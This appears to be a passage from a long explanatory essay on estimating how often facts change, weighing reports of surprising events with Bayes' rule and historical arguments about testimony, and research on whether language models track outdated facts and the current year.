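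Dates can help separate events from edits. Shrinivasan and Razniewski counted a change as real only if the new value came with a date inside the period they were studying. For footballers' teams, this test agreed with their manual classification on all 50 changes in a sample. But few kinds of fact have such dates. Almost every footballer's entry had at least one dated team, but the share was only 3.9 per cent for the number of matches played, the next best-dated property. *WikiFactDiff* (2024), a set of 327,000 Wikidata updates, has a related problem because a relation that appears for the first time may have existed for years before anyone recorded it.

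Records can also miss real changes. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) estimates half-lives by downloading web pages again after 1 hour, 12 hours, 24 hours and seven days. At first, fast-changing pages appeared more stable than pages that change at a medium rate, because live scoreboards blocked the automated downloads and so showed no changes. The 30-second half-life for the most volatile pages is still an assumption.

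### Some real rates

Records of political leaders are unusually good. Archigos, the dataset by Goemans and colleagues, has 3,025 entries for 188 countries over 130 years. If every country had existed throughout that period, the entries would cover 24,440 years in office. Many countries became independent much later, so the true total is smaller and the rates in the table are minimums. Irregular removals, such as coups, make up at most 27 per cent of entries, since regular exits, natural deaths and removals by other states account for 73 per cent.

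| Change | Record | Rate per year | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A national leader leaves office by any route | Archigos, 1875–2004 | At least 0.12 | Too low |
| A national leader leaves by a regular route | Archigos | At least 0.08 | Too low |
| A national leader dies naturally in office | Archigos | At least 0.0075 | Too low, and not adjusted for age |
| Another state removes a national leader | Archigos | At least 0.003 | Too low for the period, perhaps too high for today |
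| An American president dies or resigns | 9 cases since 1789 | 0.04 | Few cases |
| An American man dies at 65, 75 or 85 | Life tables | About 0.02, 0.04 and 0.1 | Not specific to leaders |
| The answer to a SituatedQA question changes | 157 of 322 in three years | 0.22 | Too high for facts in general |
| Editors replace a Wikipedia article's opening sentence | Median of about six weeks | About 6 | Includes rewording |

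The last two rates assume a constant hazard. Some of the invented figures in the worked examples were too low by comparison. The example of a captured head of state used a rate of 0.001 a year for removal by a foreign force, but the long-run average is at least three times that. However, that average includes two world wars, in which invading armies brought down many governments.

Records also exist for coaches and company leaders, but rates of change have to be calculated from them. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) compiled Wikidata timelines for 1,342 facts about heads of government, head coaches, chairs and owners, with start and end dates accurate to the day. They chose these four kinds of fact partly because the holders change often, so a combined rate would be too high for facts in general, but separate rates for coaches and chairs would avoid this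 problem.

The best record of product releases is often the company's own. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 followed Fable 5.1 in less than three months. That suggests a rate of more than 4 a year, twice the figure in the worked example, but a single interval is very little evidence.

### Which cases are similar enough?

Using any of these rates requires choosing a reference class, the group of similar cases that the rate is taken from. Suppose a user says that an 85-year-old president has died in the two years since a model's cutoff. The rate of natural death in office among national leaders in Archigos implies a probability of at least 1.5 per cent, while the probability for American men of 85 is about 18 per cent. Both groups are reasonable choices. Leaders have excellent medical care, and this one was recently fit enough to govern, but most leaders are much younger than 85. The probability is therefore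 probably closer to 18 per cent, though neither dataset is enough to determine it.

Every case belongs to many groups, and their rates can be very different. This is called the reference class problem. A narrower group usually resembles the case more closely but contains fewer cases, so its rate is less certain. For example, a country with an 85-year-old president may never have had another president of that age.

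Data can show which characteristics help predict change. Shrinivasan and Razniewski tried to predict which Wikidata facts had changed between 2017 and 2020. Guessing would score about 50 on their measure. Age alone scored 75 at predicting whether a footballer had changed teams, with players under 30 more likely to move. It was almost useless for predicting whether a politician had taken a new position (53) or an actor had won an award (54). The best score for predicting whether a football club had changed its head coach was only 64, and that used the text of the club's Wikipedia article. The article could date from after the change and even mention it, so a model limited to what it knew at its cutoff would probably do worse.

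A model can also combine the rate of a broad group with that of a narrow one. In Karhade's method, a new individual starts with the rate of a larger group, and the individual's own record gains weight as it grows. Suppose coaches in a league leave at a rate of 0.6 a year, but one club has changed coach six times in the past four years, a rate of 1.5. The chance of a change within eight months is 33 per cent at the league's rate and 63 per cent at the club's. If the league's rate is given the same weight as five years of evidence about the club, it contributes 3 expected changes over 5 years, and the club's record contributes 6 actual changes over 4. The combined rate is 9 changes in 9 years, or 1 a year, which gives a 49 per cent chance of a change within eight months. The choice of five years is a judgement, unless there are enough clubs to estimate how much their true rates differ.

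Rates can also change over time, so the choice of period matters. For example, Versteeg and colleagues started their survey of presidential term limits in 2000, and an earlier start would have added cases from a different political era. Zhang and Choi mention the world's tallest building, a title that passes to a new building more often as technology advances.

### When there are few precedents

Nine American presidents have left office early since 1789, eight by dying and one by resigning. But none has left early since Richard Nixon resigned in August 1974. A rate based only on the years since then would be zero, and a model using it would assign zero probability to any report that a president had died in office.

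A common remedy is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With no early departures in 52 years, it gives 1/54, or about 1.9 per cent a year, which is about half the long-run rate of 3.8 per cent. The quiet period doesn't prove that the risk has fallen, because at 3.8 per cent a year there would still be a 14 per cent chance of 52 years without an early departure. Under the rule of three, a record of n years without an event is compatible with annual rates up to about 3/n, which here is 5.8 per cent.

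The same approach works for short records of delays. If a company has met three of its last four announced release dates, Laplace's rule puts the chance that it meets the next one at 4/6, or 67 per cent. With so few real cases, the two imaginary ones, one success and one failure, strongly influence the result. The rule also starts from the assumption that success and failure are equally plausible, which is a poor assumption for an event like the capture of a president by a foreign country.

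For rare shocks, it can help to use the base rate of a broader kind of event. Foreign forces have seldom captured a sitting head of state, but Archigos contains about 73 removals of leaders by another state. The larger number makes the average rate more reliable, but that average may have little relevance to a particular country, because the risk is much higher for a leader in open conflict with a stronger power than for the prime minister of a country at peace with its neighbours.

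Whether an event has a precedent can depend on how one describes it. Before 2020, organisers had never postponed the Summer Olympics to another year. Applying Laplace's rule to the 31 Games scheduled from 1896 to 2016 gives a probability of about 3 per cent that the next Games would be postponed. But organisers had cancelled three of those 31 Games because of the world wars, so about 10 per cent did not take place in the scheduled year. A model with a 2019 cutoff could have used either figure as its prior for a report that Tokyo's Games would not take place in 2020.

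## How far should a report move the prior?

A model with a 2019 cutoff might give a 3 or a 10 per cent chance that Tokyo's Games would not take place in 2020. When a user mentions the postponement, the model has to combine this prior with the fact that someone has reported the change. Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how evidence changes a probability, shows how to do this. The arithmetic is simplest with odds, which divide the chance that a claim is true by the chance that it is false. A prior of 10 per cent, for example, is odds of 1 to 9. In this form the rule is

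posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds after the report. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(report if the claim is true) / P(report if the claim is false)

In its more familiar form, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a claim is true after the report as P(report if true) × P(true) / P(report). The probability that it is false has the same denominator, so dividing the first by the second cancels P(report) and leaves the odds form. A likelihood ratio of 1 means the report has no bearing on the claim, and a ratio below 1 means the report counts against it.

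### The same report, two priors

Suppose a source would certainly report an event that had happened and has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.05, or 20, so a report multiplies the prior odds by 20. If the source names the winner of an election between two equally strong candidates, the odds rise from 1:1 to 20:1, which is a probability of about 95 per cent. If it reports a shock with a prior probability of 0.1 per cent, the odds rise from 1:999 to 20:999, which is about 2 per cent. A reader who believed every such report would be wrong about 5 per cent of the time for elections and 98 per cent of the time for shocks.

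For the Olympics, the same ratio raises the 10 per cent prior to 69 per cent and the 3 per cent prior to 38 per cent, so the choice of reference class still matters after one report. A second independent report of the same quality raises them to 98 and 93 per cent, and the choice then hardly matters.

Each independent report multiplies the odds again:

| Independent reports | Election result | Shock |
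|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 95% | 2% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 29% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 89% |
| 4 | Over 99.99% | 99.4% |

It takes three reports to make the shock more likely than not, and four to raise its probability above 95 per cent, the level the election reached after one.

Charles Babbage argued in 1838 that enough independent witnesses can make any event credible unless its prior is zero. Earman (2000), in *Hume's Abject Failure*, showed that each witness need only be more likely to report the event when it happens than when it doesn't, even if the witness is wrong more often than right. A gossip site that would report a real shock 90 per cent of the time and an imaginary one 60 per cent of the time has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, but reports from eighteen independent sites of this kind would make the shock with a 0.1 per cent prior more likely than not.

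### Reports that share a source

Reports are independent here if, once we know whether the event happened, learning that one outlet reported it doesn't change how likely another is to report it. News reports often aren't independent in this sense. If three websites rewrite the same agency story, they count as one report with a likelihood ratio of 20, so the probability of the shock stays at 2 per cent instead of rising to 89.

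Usually a reader can't tell how much the outlets have copied. Suppose that one percentage point of each outlet's 5 per cent chance of a false report comes from hoaxes good enough to fool every outlet. If a story is false, there is then at least a 1 per cent chance that all the outlets carry it, however many there are, so their combined ratio can't exceed 100. Three reports raise the probability of the shock to 9 per cent, and a hundred leave it there. The probability of the election result still reaches 99 per cent. A small risk of a common error therefore has little effect on confidence in expected news, but it can prevent any number of similar reports from establishing a shock.

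Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same kind of ceiling in police line-ups. They assumed that the suspect is as likely to be guilty as not, and that in 1 per cent of line-ups some bias leads 90 per cent of witnesses to pick the suspect regardless of guilt. Under those assumptions, no number of unanimous witnesses could make guilt 95 per cent certain. With bias in only one line-up in ten thousand, ten unanimous witnesses were weaker evidence than three. This reversal occurs because witnesses often fail to recognise a real culprit, so a long run of agreement suggests that something is wrong with the line-up. For reports that a head of state has been captured, the ceiling would still apply but the reversal wouldn't, because every large outlet would report a real capture.

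Sources can also make the same mistake without copying or conspiring. Ahmed (2015), in *Hume and the Independent Witnesses*, argues that even witnesses who have not colluded lack the kind of independence that Babbage's argument needs. Earman accepts that this can happen in practice. Many people who say that aliens abducted them draw similar captors and describe similar medical examinations, which Earman attributes to media stories and television "documentaries". But Earman thinks it is possible in principle to arrange for independent witnesses. For news, the closest equivalent is a report from a source with separate access to the event, such as a second government or an agency with its own correspondent on the spot.

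### Why a source has no single ratio

The election and the shock had the same ratio in these examples, but one source can produce very different ratios for different claims. The denominator is the chance that the source would make this particular claim if it were false, which is a product of two chances:

P(this report if the claim is false) = P(the source publishes a false report) × P(a false report names this event)

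A source's record of accuracy helps to estimate the first factor. The second depends on which stories people tend to invent or get wrong.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that a website has a 10 per cent chance of publishing a false story on a given day, and would certainly report any of the events below if it happened. In a two-candidate election, a false story about the result has to name the loser as the winner. Among shocks, people might often invent the death of a particular film star but hardly ever the failure of a particular small bank.

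| Claim | Prior | Chance that a false story names this event | Likelihood ratio | Probability after the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named candidate won | 50% | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| A film star whom hoaxers favour has died | 0.1% | 1 in 5 | 50 | 5% |
| A little-known bank has failed | 0.1% | 1 in 500 | 5,000 | 83% |

The film star's death and the bank's failure have the same prior and come from the same website, but a reader should doubt the first and probably believe the second. Estimating one ratio for the website and applying it to everything published there would be a mistake.

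### Hume, Price and Earman on testimony

In *Of Miracles* (1748), David Hume proposed that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event. He also held that testimony loses force in proportion to how unusual the reported event is, and quoted a Roman saying about a story too incredible to believe even from Cato, a statesman famous for honesty. Applying the maxim to ordinary news means comparing the chance of the event with the chance that the source is wrong. A shock with a prior of 0.1 per cent fails the test if the source reporting it is wrong 5 per cent of the time.

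Richard Price, who had prepared Thomas Bayes's work on probability for publication, replied to Hume in *Four Dissertations* (1767). He imagined a newspaper that is right two times out of three and prints nine uncommon stories, such as a death by lightning, the birth of triplets and a person's hundredth birthday. Each event is much less common than an error in the newspaper, so a reader following Hume's rule would reject all nine stories, although by assumption six are true. Price also used the example of a lottery, where the odds against any particular order of draws are enormous, but everyone believes an ordinary report of the result. He concluded that when a source is right two times out of three, the odds are 2 to 1 in favor of whatever it reports, however improbable the event was beforehand.

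Price allowed for cases in which someone has a reason to lie. People would readily believe that number 1500 came first in a lottery but would hesitate over number 1, which is just as likely but makes a better story. If a group of friends had bet on a certain number, they would doubt a messenger who knew of the bet and said their number had come up, but would believe the same news from a stranger who knew nothing about it.

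Earman's reconstruction shows that Hume and Price were right about different cases. Suppose a witness is wrong one time in ten and reports that ticket 79 has won a lottery with 1,000 tickets. If the witness's errors are spread evenly over the other numbers, the report is 90 per cent likely to be true, as Price maintained, and it would be just as likely with a million tickets. Suppose the same witness reports a white ball from an urn that contains one white ball and 999 black ones. This event has the same prior as the lottery result, 0.1 per cent, but the probability that the ball was white is only 1 in 112. The results differ because a mistaken witness could name any of 999 wrong numbers in the lottery, and so is very unlikely to name 79, whereas a witness who is wrong about a black ball always reports a white one.

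A witness's motive to report a particular number can make the lottery case resemble the urn case. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered a witness with an interest in announcing number 79, and Earman gives a side bet as an example of such an interest. If all the witness's false reports named 79, the probability that it had won would fall from 90 per cent to 1 in 112.

In *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, Millican (2025) argues that Hume and Price both wrongly assume that a given kind of testimony has a fixed strength whatever it reports. His corrected maxim says that a report can raise an improbable event's probability above 50 per cent only if a false report of that event would be less probable than the event itself. In the table above, each event had a prior of 0.1 per cent, so the bank report passes the test, with a 0.02 per cent chance of a false report, while the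 film star report fails at 2 per cent. Millican's earlier article, *Earman on Hume on Miracles* (2013), describes Earman's book as an abusive and merciless attack on Hume, but he now also holds that Hume's original maxim fails, though Hume's insight that base rates matter survives.

### A detailed report of a shock

A report might state that foreign troops captured a president at 3.40 in the morning at a named airfield. Hume's principle suggests that these details make the report harder to believe, since a capture at that minute and place is much less probable than a capture in general. On Price's view, the details make no difference unless they give someone a reason to lie, and the report deserves as much trust as its source.

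On Earman's analysis, the report combines the two kinds of case. Its main claim is like the white ball, because the president is either captured or not and anyone inventing a capture would make the same claim. The time and place are like the lottery number. If 1,000 combinations of time and place were equally plausible, a capture with these details would be 1,000 times less probable than a capture of some kind, but a false report with these details would also be 1,000 times less probable than some false report of a capture. The two factors cancel, so the reader still has to judge how often people invent a capture of this president. Neutral details therefore shouldn't change belief, but details that inventors favour, such as a capture on the anniversary of the president's own coup, should lower it.

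Details become more useful when there is a second report to compare them with. Two independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 20, raise the probability of a shock from 0.1 per cent to 29 per cent. If both also name the same airfield out of 100 equally plausible ones, the probability rises to about 98 per cent, because two writers who each invented an airfield would have a 1 per cent chance of agreeing. This assumes that real reports would get the airfield right and that neither writer has seen the other's report, since a copied report would name the same airfield even if the original were false.

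### False reports that fit the calendar

A person who wants to spread false news can choose a date when people expect a change and name a plausible winner. Hume described the same thing in village gossip, where two young people of equal rank had only to meet twice for the whole neighbourhood to say they were marrying. Honest newsrooms can make believable errors too. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, mention that *Der Spiegel* published an obituary of the elder George Bush on its website in December 2012, almost six years before he died. News organisations write obituaries in advance for the old and famous, so one published by accident is most likely to report a death that readers would find believable.

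A schedule raises the prior, but it doesn't make the source more reliable, so it shouldn't be counted again when weighing the report. It can even increase the chance that a false report names this event. Suppose a partisan account would certainly announce its candidate's victory after a win and would be 80 per cent likely to announce it after a loss. The likelihood ratio is 1.25, so in an even race the announcement raises the probability of a win only from 50 to about 56 per cent.

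However, a fabricator can exploit only what the schedule leaves open. After a term-limited president's last scheduled day, anyone who reports that the president has left office will almost always be right, whatever their motives, but they could still do harm by inventing the successor's name. The schedule can also help readers spot some fabrications, since an election result dated before the polls closed is almost certainly false.

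False reports of a scheduled event's result are also likely to be contradicted quickly, because reporters know in advance where to be. If two equally good and independent sources name different winners of an even race, their ratios cancel and the reader is back at 50 per cent. A third source that agrees with one of them breaks the tie and changes how far the reader should trust each source. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensic science, gives an example in which three witnesses are equally prone to lie and two of them contradict the third. The probability that a witness told the truth is then 83 per cent for each of the two and 76 per cent for the third.

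### False reports that are dramatic

Another objection is that people who make up claims like drama at least as much as plausibility. Hume thought that the pleasure of surprise and wonder makes people more willing to believe and repeat marvels, and Price agreed that marvellous stories tempt people to deceive. If so, perhaps a model should discount dramatic claims and ignore whether the change was scheduled.

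Zubiaga (2018), in *Learning Class-specific Word Representations for Early Detection of Hoaxes in Social Media*, collected Twitter posts from 2012 to 2014 that contained "RIP" followed by the name of someone listed in Wikidata, and kept names that appeared at least 50 times in a day. Of the 4,007 resulting reports, 2,301 concerned real deaths, 614 were fake and 1,092 commemorated people who had died earlier. Excluding the commemorations, 79 per cent of the reports were true, or odds of 3.7 to 1.

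These odds are surprisingly good for such improbable events. If the people in the collection had on average a 1 per cent chance of dying in a year, the chance of a death on one particular day was about 1 in 36,500. Raising that to odds of 3.7 to 1 takes a likelihood ratio of about 137,000. Death hoaxes are common overall, but a widely shared hoax about a particular person on a particular day is even rarer than that person's death on that day. A model that compared the tiny prior with the general frequency of hoaxes, as Hume's maxim seems to recommend, would reject most of the true reports.

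Individuals differ widely from this average. Zubiaga gives the example of a hoax about the death of Justin Bieber, who was about twenty at the time. The chance that a person of that age dies in a given year is nearer 0.1 per cent, so even with the same ratio, the probability that a report of his death was true would be about 27 per cent. For a star who is often the subject of such hoaxes, both the ratio and the probability would be lower. The data are also old and come from one platform.

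The lack of a schedule lowers the prior of a shock, while a dramatic story's appeal to fabricators lowers the likelihood ratio. For a dull shock, such as the failure of the small bank, only the prior is lower. A sensational claim about a scheduled event, such as an announcement that the losing candidate really won the election, can have a low ratio even though everyone knew the date. Ignoring the calendar would mean giving the bank's failure the same prior as a bank's planned change of chairman.

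### People ask about what has happened

The priors so far describe events picked in advance, but the claims that reach a model are not a random sample of possible events. People usually mention a coup because they have heard about one. Someone asking about an event is therefore evidence that it happened, and a model that relies on a low prior alone can be much too sceptical.

The earlier example of 500 possible shocks, of which five happen in an average year, shows how large this effect can be. Suppose each real shock comes up in 1,000 conversations with a model, and there are hoaxes about 50 of the others, each of which comes up in 20 conversations. The model will receive 5,000 true claims and 1,000 false ones. A claim that one of these shocks has happened is then 83 per cent likely to be true, although each shock had a prior of only 1 per cent.

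The effect is weaker for scheduled changes. People ask who won an election before the vote, during the count and afterwards, so the question alone is weak evidence of a result. Hardly anyone asks about the capture of a particular president unless something has prompted the question. Selection therefore narrows the gap between scheduled changes and shocks, but the prior still matters. In the same example, the probability after a claim would be only 33 per cent if each shock had a 0.1 per cent chance of happening and everything else, including the hoaxes, stayed the same.

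A user's question is also not independent of the report that prompted it. If the user read a hoax and then asked about it, the question is no further evidence that the event happened. How much a question should move the prior depends on who is asking. Novelists and people testing models for gullibility bring up invented events on purpose, so a dramatic claim in their messages may be false far more often than true.

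### When silence counts

Sources that don't mention a change can be evidence too. Logic textbooks often treat arguments from a lack of evidence as fallacies, but Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, contend that they can be legitimate and that the textbook examples are merely weak. The likelihood ratio of silence is the chance of hearing nothing if the change happened, divided by the chance of hearing nothing if it didn't.

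Suppose a company has announced that its chief executive will retire on 1 March, and the prior for the departure is 95 per cent, or 19 to 1. In June, a model searches for recent pages about the company and finds no mention of a retirement or a successor. If the chance of finding no mention was 5 per cent had the chief executive left, and 100 per cent otherwise, the odds fall to 0.95 to 1. The probability that the chief executive has left is then 49 per cent. Pages from June that describe the old chief executive as still in the job would lower it further, because they are direct evidence against the departure.

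Silence counts only under certain conditions. Pedersen and Kallestrup adopt five from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg:

- There is a source that the person relies on.
- The source reliably covers the subject.
- Enough time has passed for the source to find and publish the news.
- The source has in fact been silent.
- The person would have noticed a report.

Goldberg writes in *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, a 2022 newspaper article, that anyone who hasn't heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed can safely assume it is still standing. But a friend of Goldberg's wrongly refused to believe that extreme poverty had fallen sharply, because he assumed he would have heard about it. The fall had received little coverage. Goldberg adds that it is especially risky to rely on a lack of local news, because many local outlets have closed. If a small-town mayor's term has ended, the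 prior that a successor has taken office might be 90 per cent. If there was an 80 per cent chance that no page would mention the successor, finding no mention lowers that prior only to 88 per cent.

A model's training data always fails the third condition for post-cutoff claims, so the absence of a claimed event from that data isn't evidence against it. The date of each search result matters for the same reason. A page from February can't show that the chief executive stayed on after 1 March, and an undated page is hardly better.

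A lack of coverage can also be a sign that the search has failed. Suppose an American president's last term ended in January, and the pages found from March mention neither a successor nor the president staying in office. Either outcome would have been enormous news, so the more likely explanation is that pages are missing or misdated.

How strongly silence from established outlets counts against a report of a shock depends mostly on how much time has passed. Suppose several posts have raised the probability of a capture to 50 per cent, and twenty minutes later no established outlet has mentioned it. If there was an 80 per cent chance that they would not yet have reported a real capture, the probability falls only to 44 per cent. If they are still silent the next day, when the chance of silence after a real capture might be 2 per cent, the probability falls to about 2 per cent.

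According to *Some Like it Hoax* (2017), a significant share of hoaxes on social networks spread quickly, with a peak in the first two hours. Later posts help tell them from real news. Zubiaga trained a classifier to sort the death reports into real, fake and commemorative, using the wording of the posts and information about the users. Its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.65 with only the first post to 0.73 after ten minutes and 0.77 after five hours.

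## Do language models know which facts change, and when?

To assign a prior probability to a claimed change, a model needs some idea of how often facts of that kind change, how likely this particular fact is to have changed, how much time has passed and which outcomes are plausible. Researchers have studied these abilities separately, mostly in small open models whose internals they can inspect.

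### Kinds of fact

*MULAN* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models distinguish facts that change from facts that don't. It sorted 35 kinds of fact from Wikidata into three groups. Twelve have a single permanent answer, such as a person's place of birth. Ten have several permanent answers, such as the countries that border France. The other thirteen have answers that change over time, such as the team a footballer plays for.

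The group with several permanent answers serves as a control. Training text isn't in date order, so a footballer's successive clubs appear in it in much the same way as France's neighbours do. A model that had learned only that some questions have several answers would treat both kinds of question alike.

Confidence, measured as the probability a model gives to the first word or word fragment of its answer, was lowest for changing facts in all six models. For Llama 2 it averaged 0.55 for single permanent answers, 0.41 for several permanent answers and 0.28 for changing facts. The models' answers also scored lower on changing facts, at 17 to 32 out of 100 compared with 48 to 59 for single permanent answers, so the low confidence may partly reflect poor knowledge. In the chat version of Llama 2, confidence fell only from 0.88 to 0.79, while the score fell from 56 to 32.

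Fierro and colleagues then trained linear probes on the models' activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. A linear probe is a simple classifier that only takes a weighted sum of those numbers, so if it can separate two groups of facts, the activations must contain the distinction in an accessible form. They trained the probes on some kinds of fact and tested them on others, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising that footballers change clubs.

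The probes separated changing from permanent facts with 74 to 89 per cent accuracy, while a classifier that saw only the wording of the questions scored 60 to 64 per cent. The subjects' fame didn't explain the result either. In one band of similarly well-known subjects, probes were right 85 to 95 per cent of the time, while a rule based only on fame would have scored 46 per cent. A check with random labels was less reassuring for one model, Alpaca. When changing facts were compared with facts that have several permanent answers, its probe also learned the random labels fairly easily, though not as easily as the real ones.

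All six models date from 2023 and have about 7 billion parameters, so these figures are out of date. They also measure only whether a model knows that a fact can change, while a prior also requires knowing how soon. A model could know that monarchs and football coaches both get replaced without knowing that coaches are replaced much sooner.

Piryani and colleagues tested six newer open models on that harder question by having them choose among the twelve classes for how soon an answer would change. The best result came from Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 when it was given a few examples. Its answers matched Llama 3.3's labels 52 per cent of the time, or 79 per cent if a neighbouring class also counts as correct.

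An error of one class can matter a good deal, because a model that confused "a few months" with "a year" would start from a very different prior. With a constant hazard, a fact that lasts four months on average has an 86 per cent chance of changing within eight months of the cutoff, while one that lasts a year on average has a 49 per cent chance.

To handle scheduled changes, a model must also notice when an answer is about to start changing faster. Piryani and colleagues gave Gemma 3 the same question in two contexts that called for different rates of change, as with the Olympic medal table. Gemma 3 chose the right rate in 47 per cent of the first contexts and 45 per cent of the second, but it got both right for only 15 per cent of questions. If its successes in the two contexts had been independent, it would have got both right for about 21 per cent. The model seems to have tended to choose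 the same rate for a question in both contexts.

### Has this fact changed?

Elbadry and colleagues studied particular facts rather than kinds of fact. They used their 1,342 facts about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners to ask six open models 3,511 questions, such as who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. The models had 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. For each model, the researchers trained a linear probe to detect whether the answer had changed since the cutoff, using the model's activations as it began its answer.

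The probes had AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen changed fact gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Existing methods that rely on a model's uncertainty or on signs that its answer is wrong averaged 0.49 to 0.57.

A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is out of date, because models recall outdated names fluently. When a post had changed hands and the model named an earlier holder, its answer was more confident than the typical correct answer 31 per cent of the time. This is compatible with Fierro and colleagues' finding that models are less confident about changing facts. Elbadry and colleagues' four kinds of fact all change, so a general drop in confidence for such facts doesn't show which ones have changed.

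### What could the probe be detecting?

Unless the training data included text from after the cutoff, the model's activations can't contain a record of a change that happened later. The probe must be using something else that correlates with change.

One possible clue is the year in the question, since a question about 2026 can involve a change after a 2022 cutoff but a question about 2015 can't. Elbadry and colleagues therefore restricted the test to questions about years after each model's cutoff, which lowered the scores by 0.07 on average. The scores of 0.83 to 0.95 already reflect this restriction. The year still provides some clue, though, because someone is more likely to have left by 2026 than by 2024.

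A probe could also be detecting the role. If coaches left at a rate of 0.6 a year and heads of government at 0.2, 70 per cent of the coaches and 33 per cent of the heads of government would have left two years after the cutoff. On a test with equal numbers of each, a probe that detected only the role would score about 0.68. Elbadry and colleagues put no fact in both the training and the test questions, but they used the same four roles in both and don't report separate scores for each role.

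Time in post could also help the probe, since a president in the eighth year of an eight-year limit is about to leave office. Announcements could help as well, because training text may mention a resignation before it takes effect or name a president-elect before the inauguration. Elbadry and colleagues don't control for time in post or announcements. A probe that relied on term limits and announcements would be very useful for scheduled changes and useless for unexpected ones, but they don't report separate results for planned and sudden departures.

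Another of their experiments suggests that some models had information about the successors. They identified a pattern in the activations that distinguishes outdated answers about heads of government from correct ones, then artificially strengthened it. This lowered the score of the outdated name in all five models tested and raised the score of the current holder, though barely in Llama 2. The increase was by far the largest in Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The successors took office after the published cutoff, but the training data could still have included information about them. They may already have been prominent, their appointments may already have been public, or the data may have run past that date.

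The high scores are a reason for caution. Shrinivasan and Razniewski had little success predicting which football clubs had changed coach, even when they used Wikipedia articles. Their measure was different, but it would be surprising if small language models could predict dismissals so much better.

Elbadry and colleagues gave pairs of models identical questions about changes that fell between the two models' cutoffs. Across twelve pairs, the probe gave the model with the earlier cutoff the higher score in 97.5 to 99.8 per cent of comparisons. The role, the fame of the organisation and the year in the question were the same for both models, so the researchers conclude that the probe detects what each model knows, not features of the question.

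This conclusion has two problems. First, each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depend on that model's cutoff. Each probe could have learned roughly which years come after the cutoff, and the two probes would then score the same question differently without any information about the particular fact. Second, every fact in the comparison had changed. The earlier model's score was higher than the later model's, but the test can't show that the earlier model would have scored lower on a similar fact that stayed the same. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark based on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, includes this kind of control, with questions about units that the reform left unchanged.

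When answering, the models seem to make little use of whatever the probe detects. Removing the pattern that distinguishes outdated answers changed none of 300 answers from Llama 2 and fewer than 10 per cent of answers from each of three other models. Elbadry and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to the largest models.

### How much time has passed?

Developers often tell a model today's date, but a model can repeat a date without taking it into account. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measures which year a model treats as current in two ways. One is to ask the model, for example by having it write a story that opens with the current year. The other is to infer the year from verb tense. After "In 1960 there", a model will usually continue with "was" or "were". The implied current year is the first year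 that, when put in place of 1960, makes "is", "are" and "will" more likely than the past forms.

Verb tense was a good guide to the age of the training data. In 13 base models, which have learned only to continue text, the year implied by verb tense was wrong by ten months on average, compared with 2.7 years for the method that Cheng and colleagues used to estimate effective cutoffs. Models learn to state the year when developers later train them to follow instructions. When van Adrichem and colleagues moved every year in that later training data forward by 200, the model said the year was 2223.

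They then tried to change the year by adding an instruction such as "The current year is 2029", using 351 different years from 1900 to 2250. When asked the year, a small model, OLMo 2, that they had trained with such instructions gave the instructed year in 94.6 per cent of cases, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched the instruction in only 1.7 per cent.

Results for newer models were similar but less uniform:

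| Model | Stated year matched the instruction | Year implied by verb tense matched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 23% | 40% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 99% | 31% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 30% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 100% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 100% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 100% | 53% |

The largest Qwen model adjusted its tenses about half the time, so the split may become smaller in larger models, though Gemma 3 shows no such trend. Most of the years in the test were also far from any realistic date. In detailed results for OLMo 2, an instruction giving the year as 2029 produced an implied year of 2029, but one giving 2041 produced an implied year of 2024. A model that has to allow for only a year or two after its cutoff may therefore do better than the averages.

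A model with this split might correctly say that it is 2027 and still write that there "will be" an election in 2026. Such errors matter most for scheduled changes. Verb tense is only an indirect sign, though. Van Adrichem and colleagues didn't test whether a model becomes less sure that an official is still in office after learning that three more years have passed, which is how its prior should adjust.

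The date to count from is also uncertain. Pęzik and colleagues found that models often have several partial cutoffs, corresponding to different phases of training. In OLMo 2, the year implied by verb tense rose from 2021 to 2023 between the first and second phases.

### Outdated answers from up-to-date models

A model's first answer can be out of date even when its training data includes the newer fact. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) collected 8,746 cases from Wikidata in which one person succeeded another in a post between 2010 and 2024. They measured the probabilities that four open base models assigned to the old and new names, with and without a date in the question. To exclude changes that a model had never learned, they kept only cases where it assigned the new name a reasonably high probability once the question included a date from the new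 holder's term.

In 4 to 10 per cent of the remaining cases, the model preferred the old name when asked who holds the post but the new name when the question included the date. The rate was highest for heads of state in every model, reaching 23.5 per cent in one. Hossain and colleagues suggest that models may prefer the older name because it appears in more of the training text, but they test this only indirectly.

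Putting a date in front of the original question switched the preference to the new name in 61 to 81 per cent of these conflicting cases, while an instruction to give the most up-to-date answer did so in only 15 to 42 per cent. A specific date seems to help a model retrieve the right memory more than a general request for current information does.

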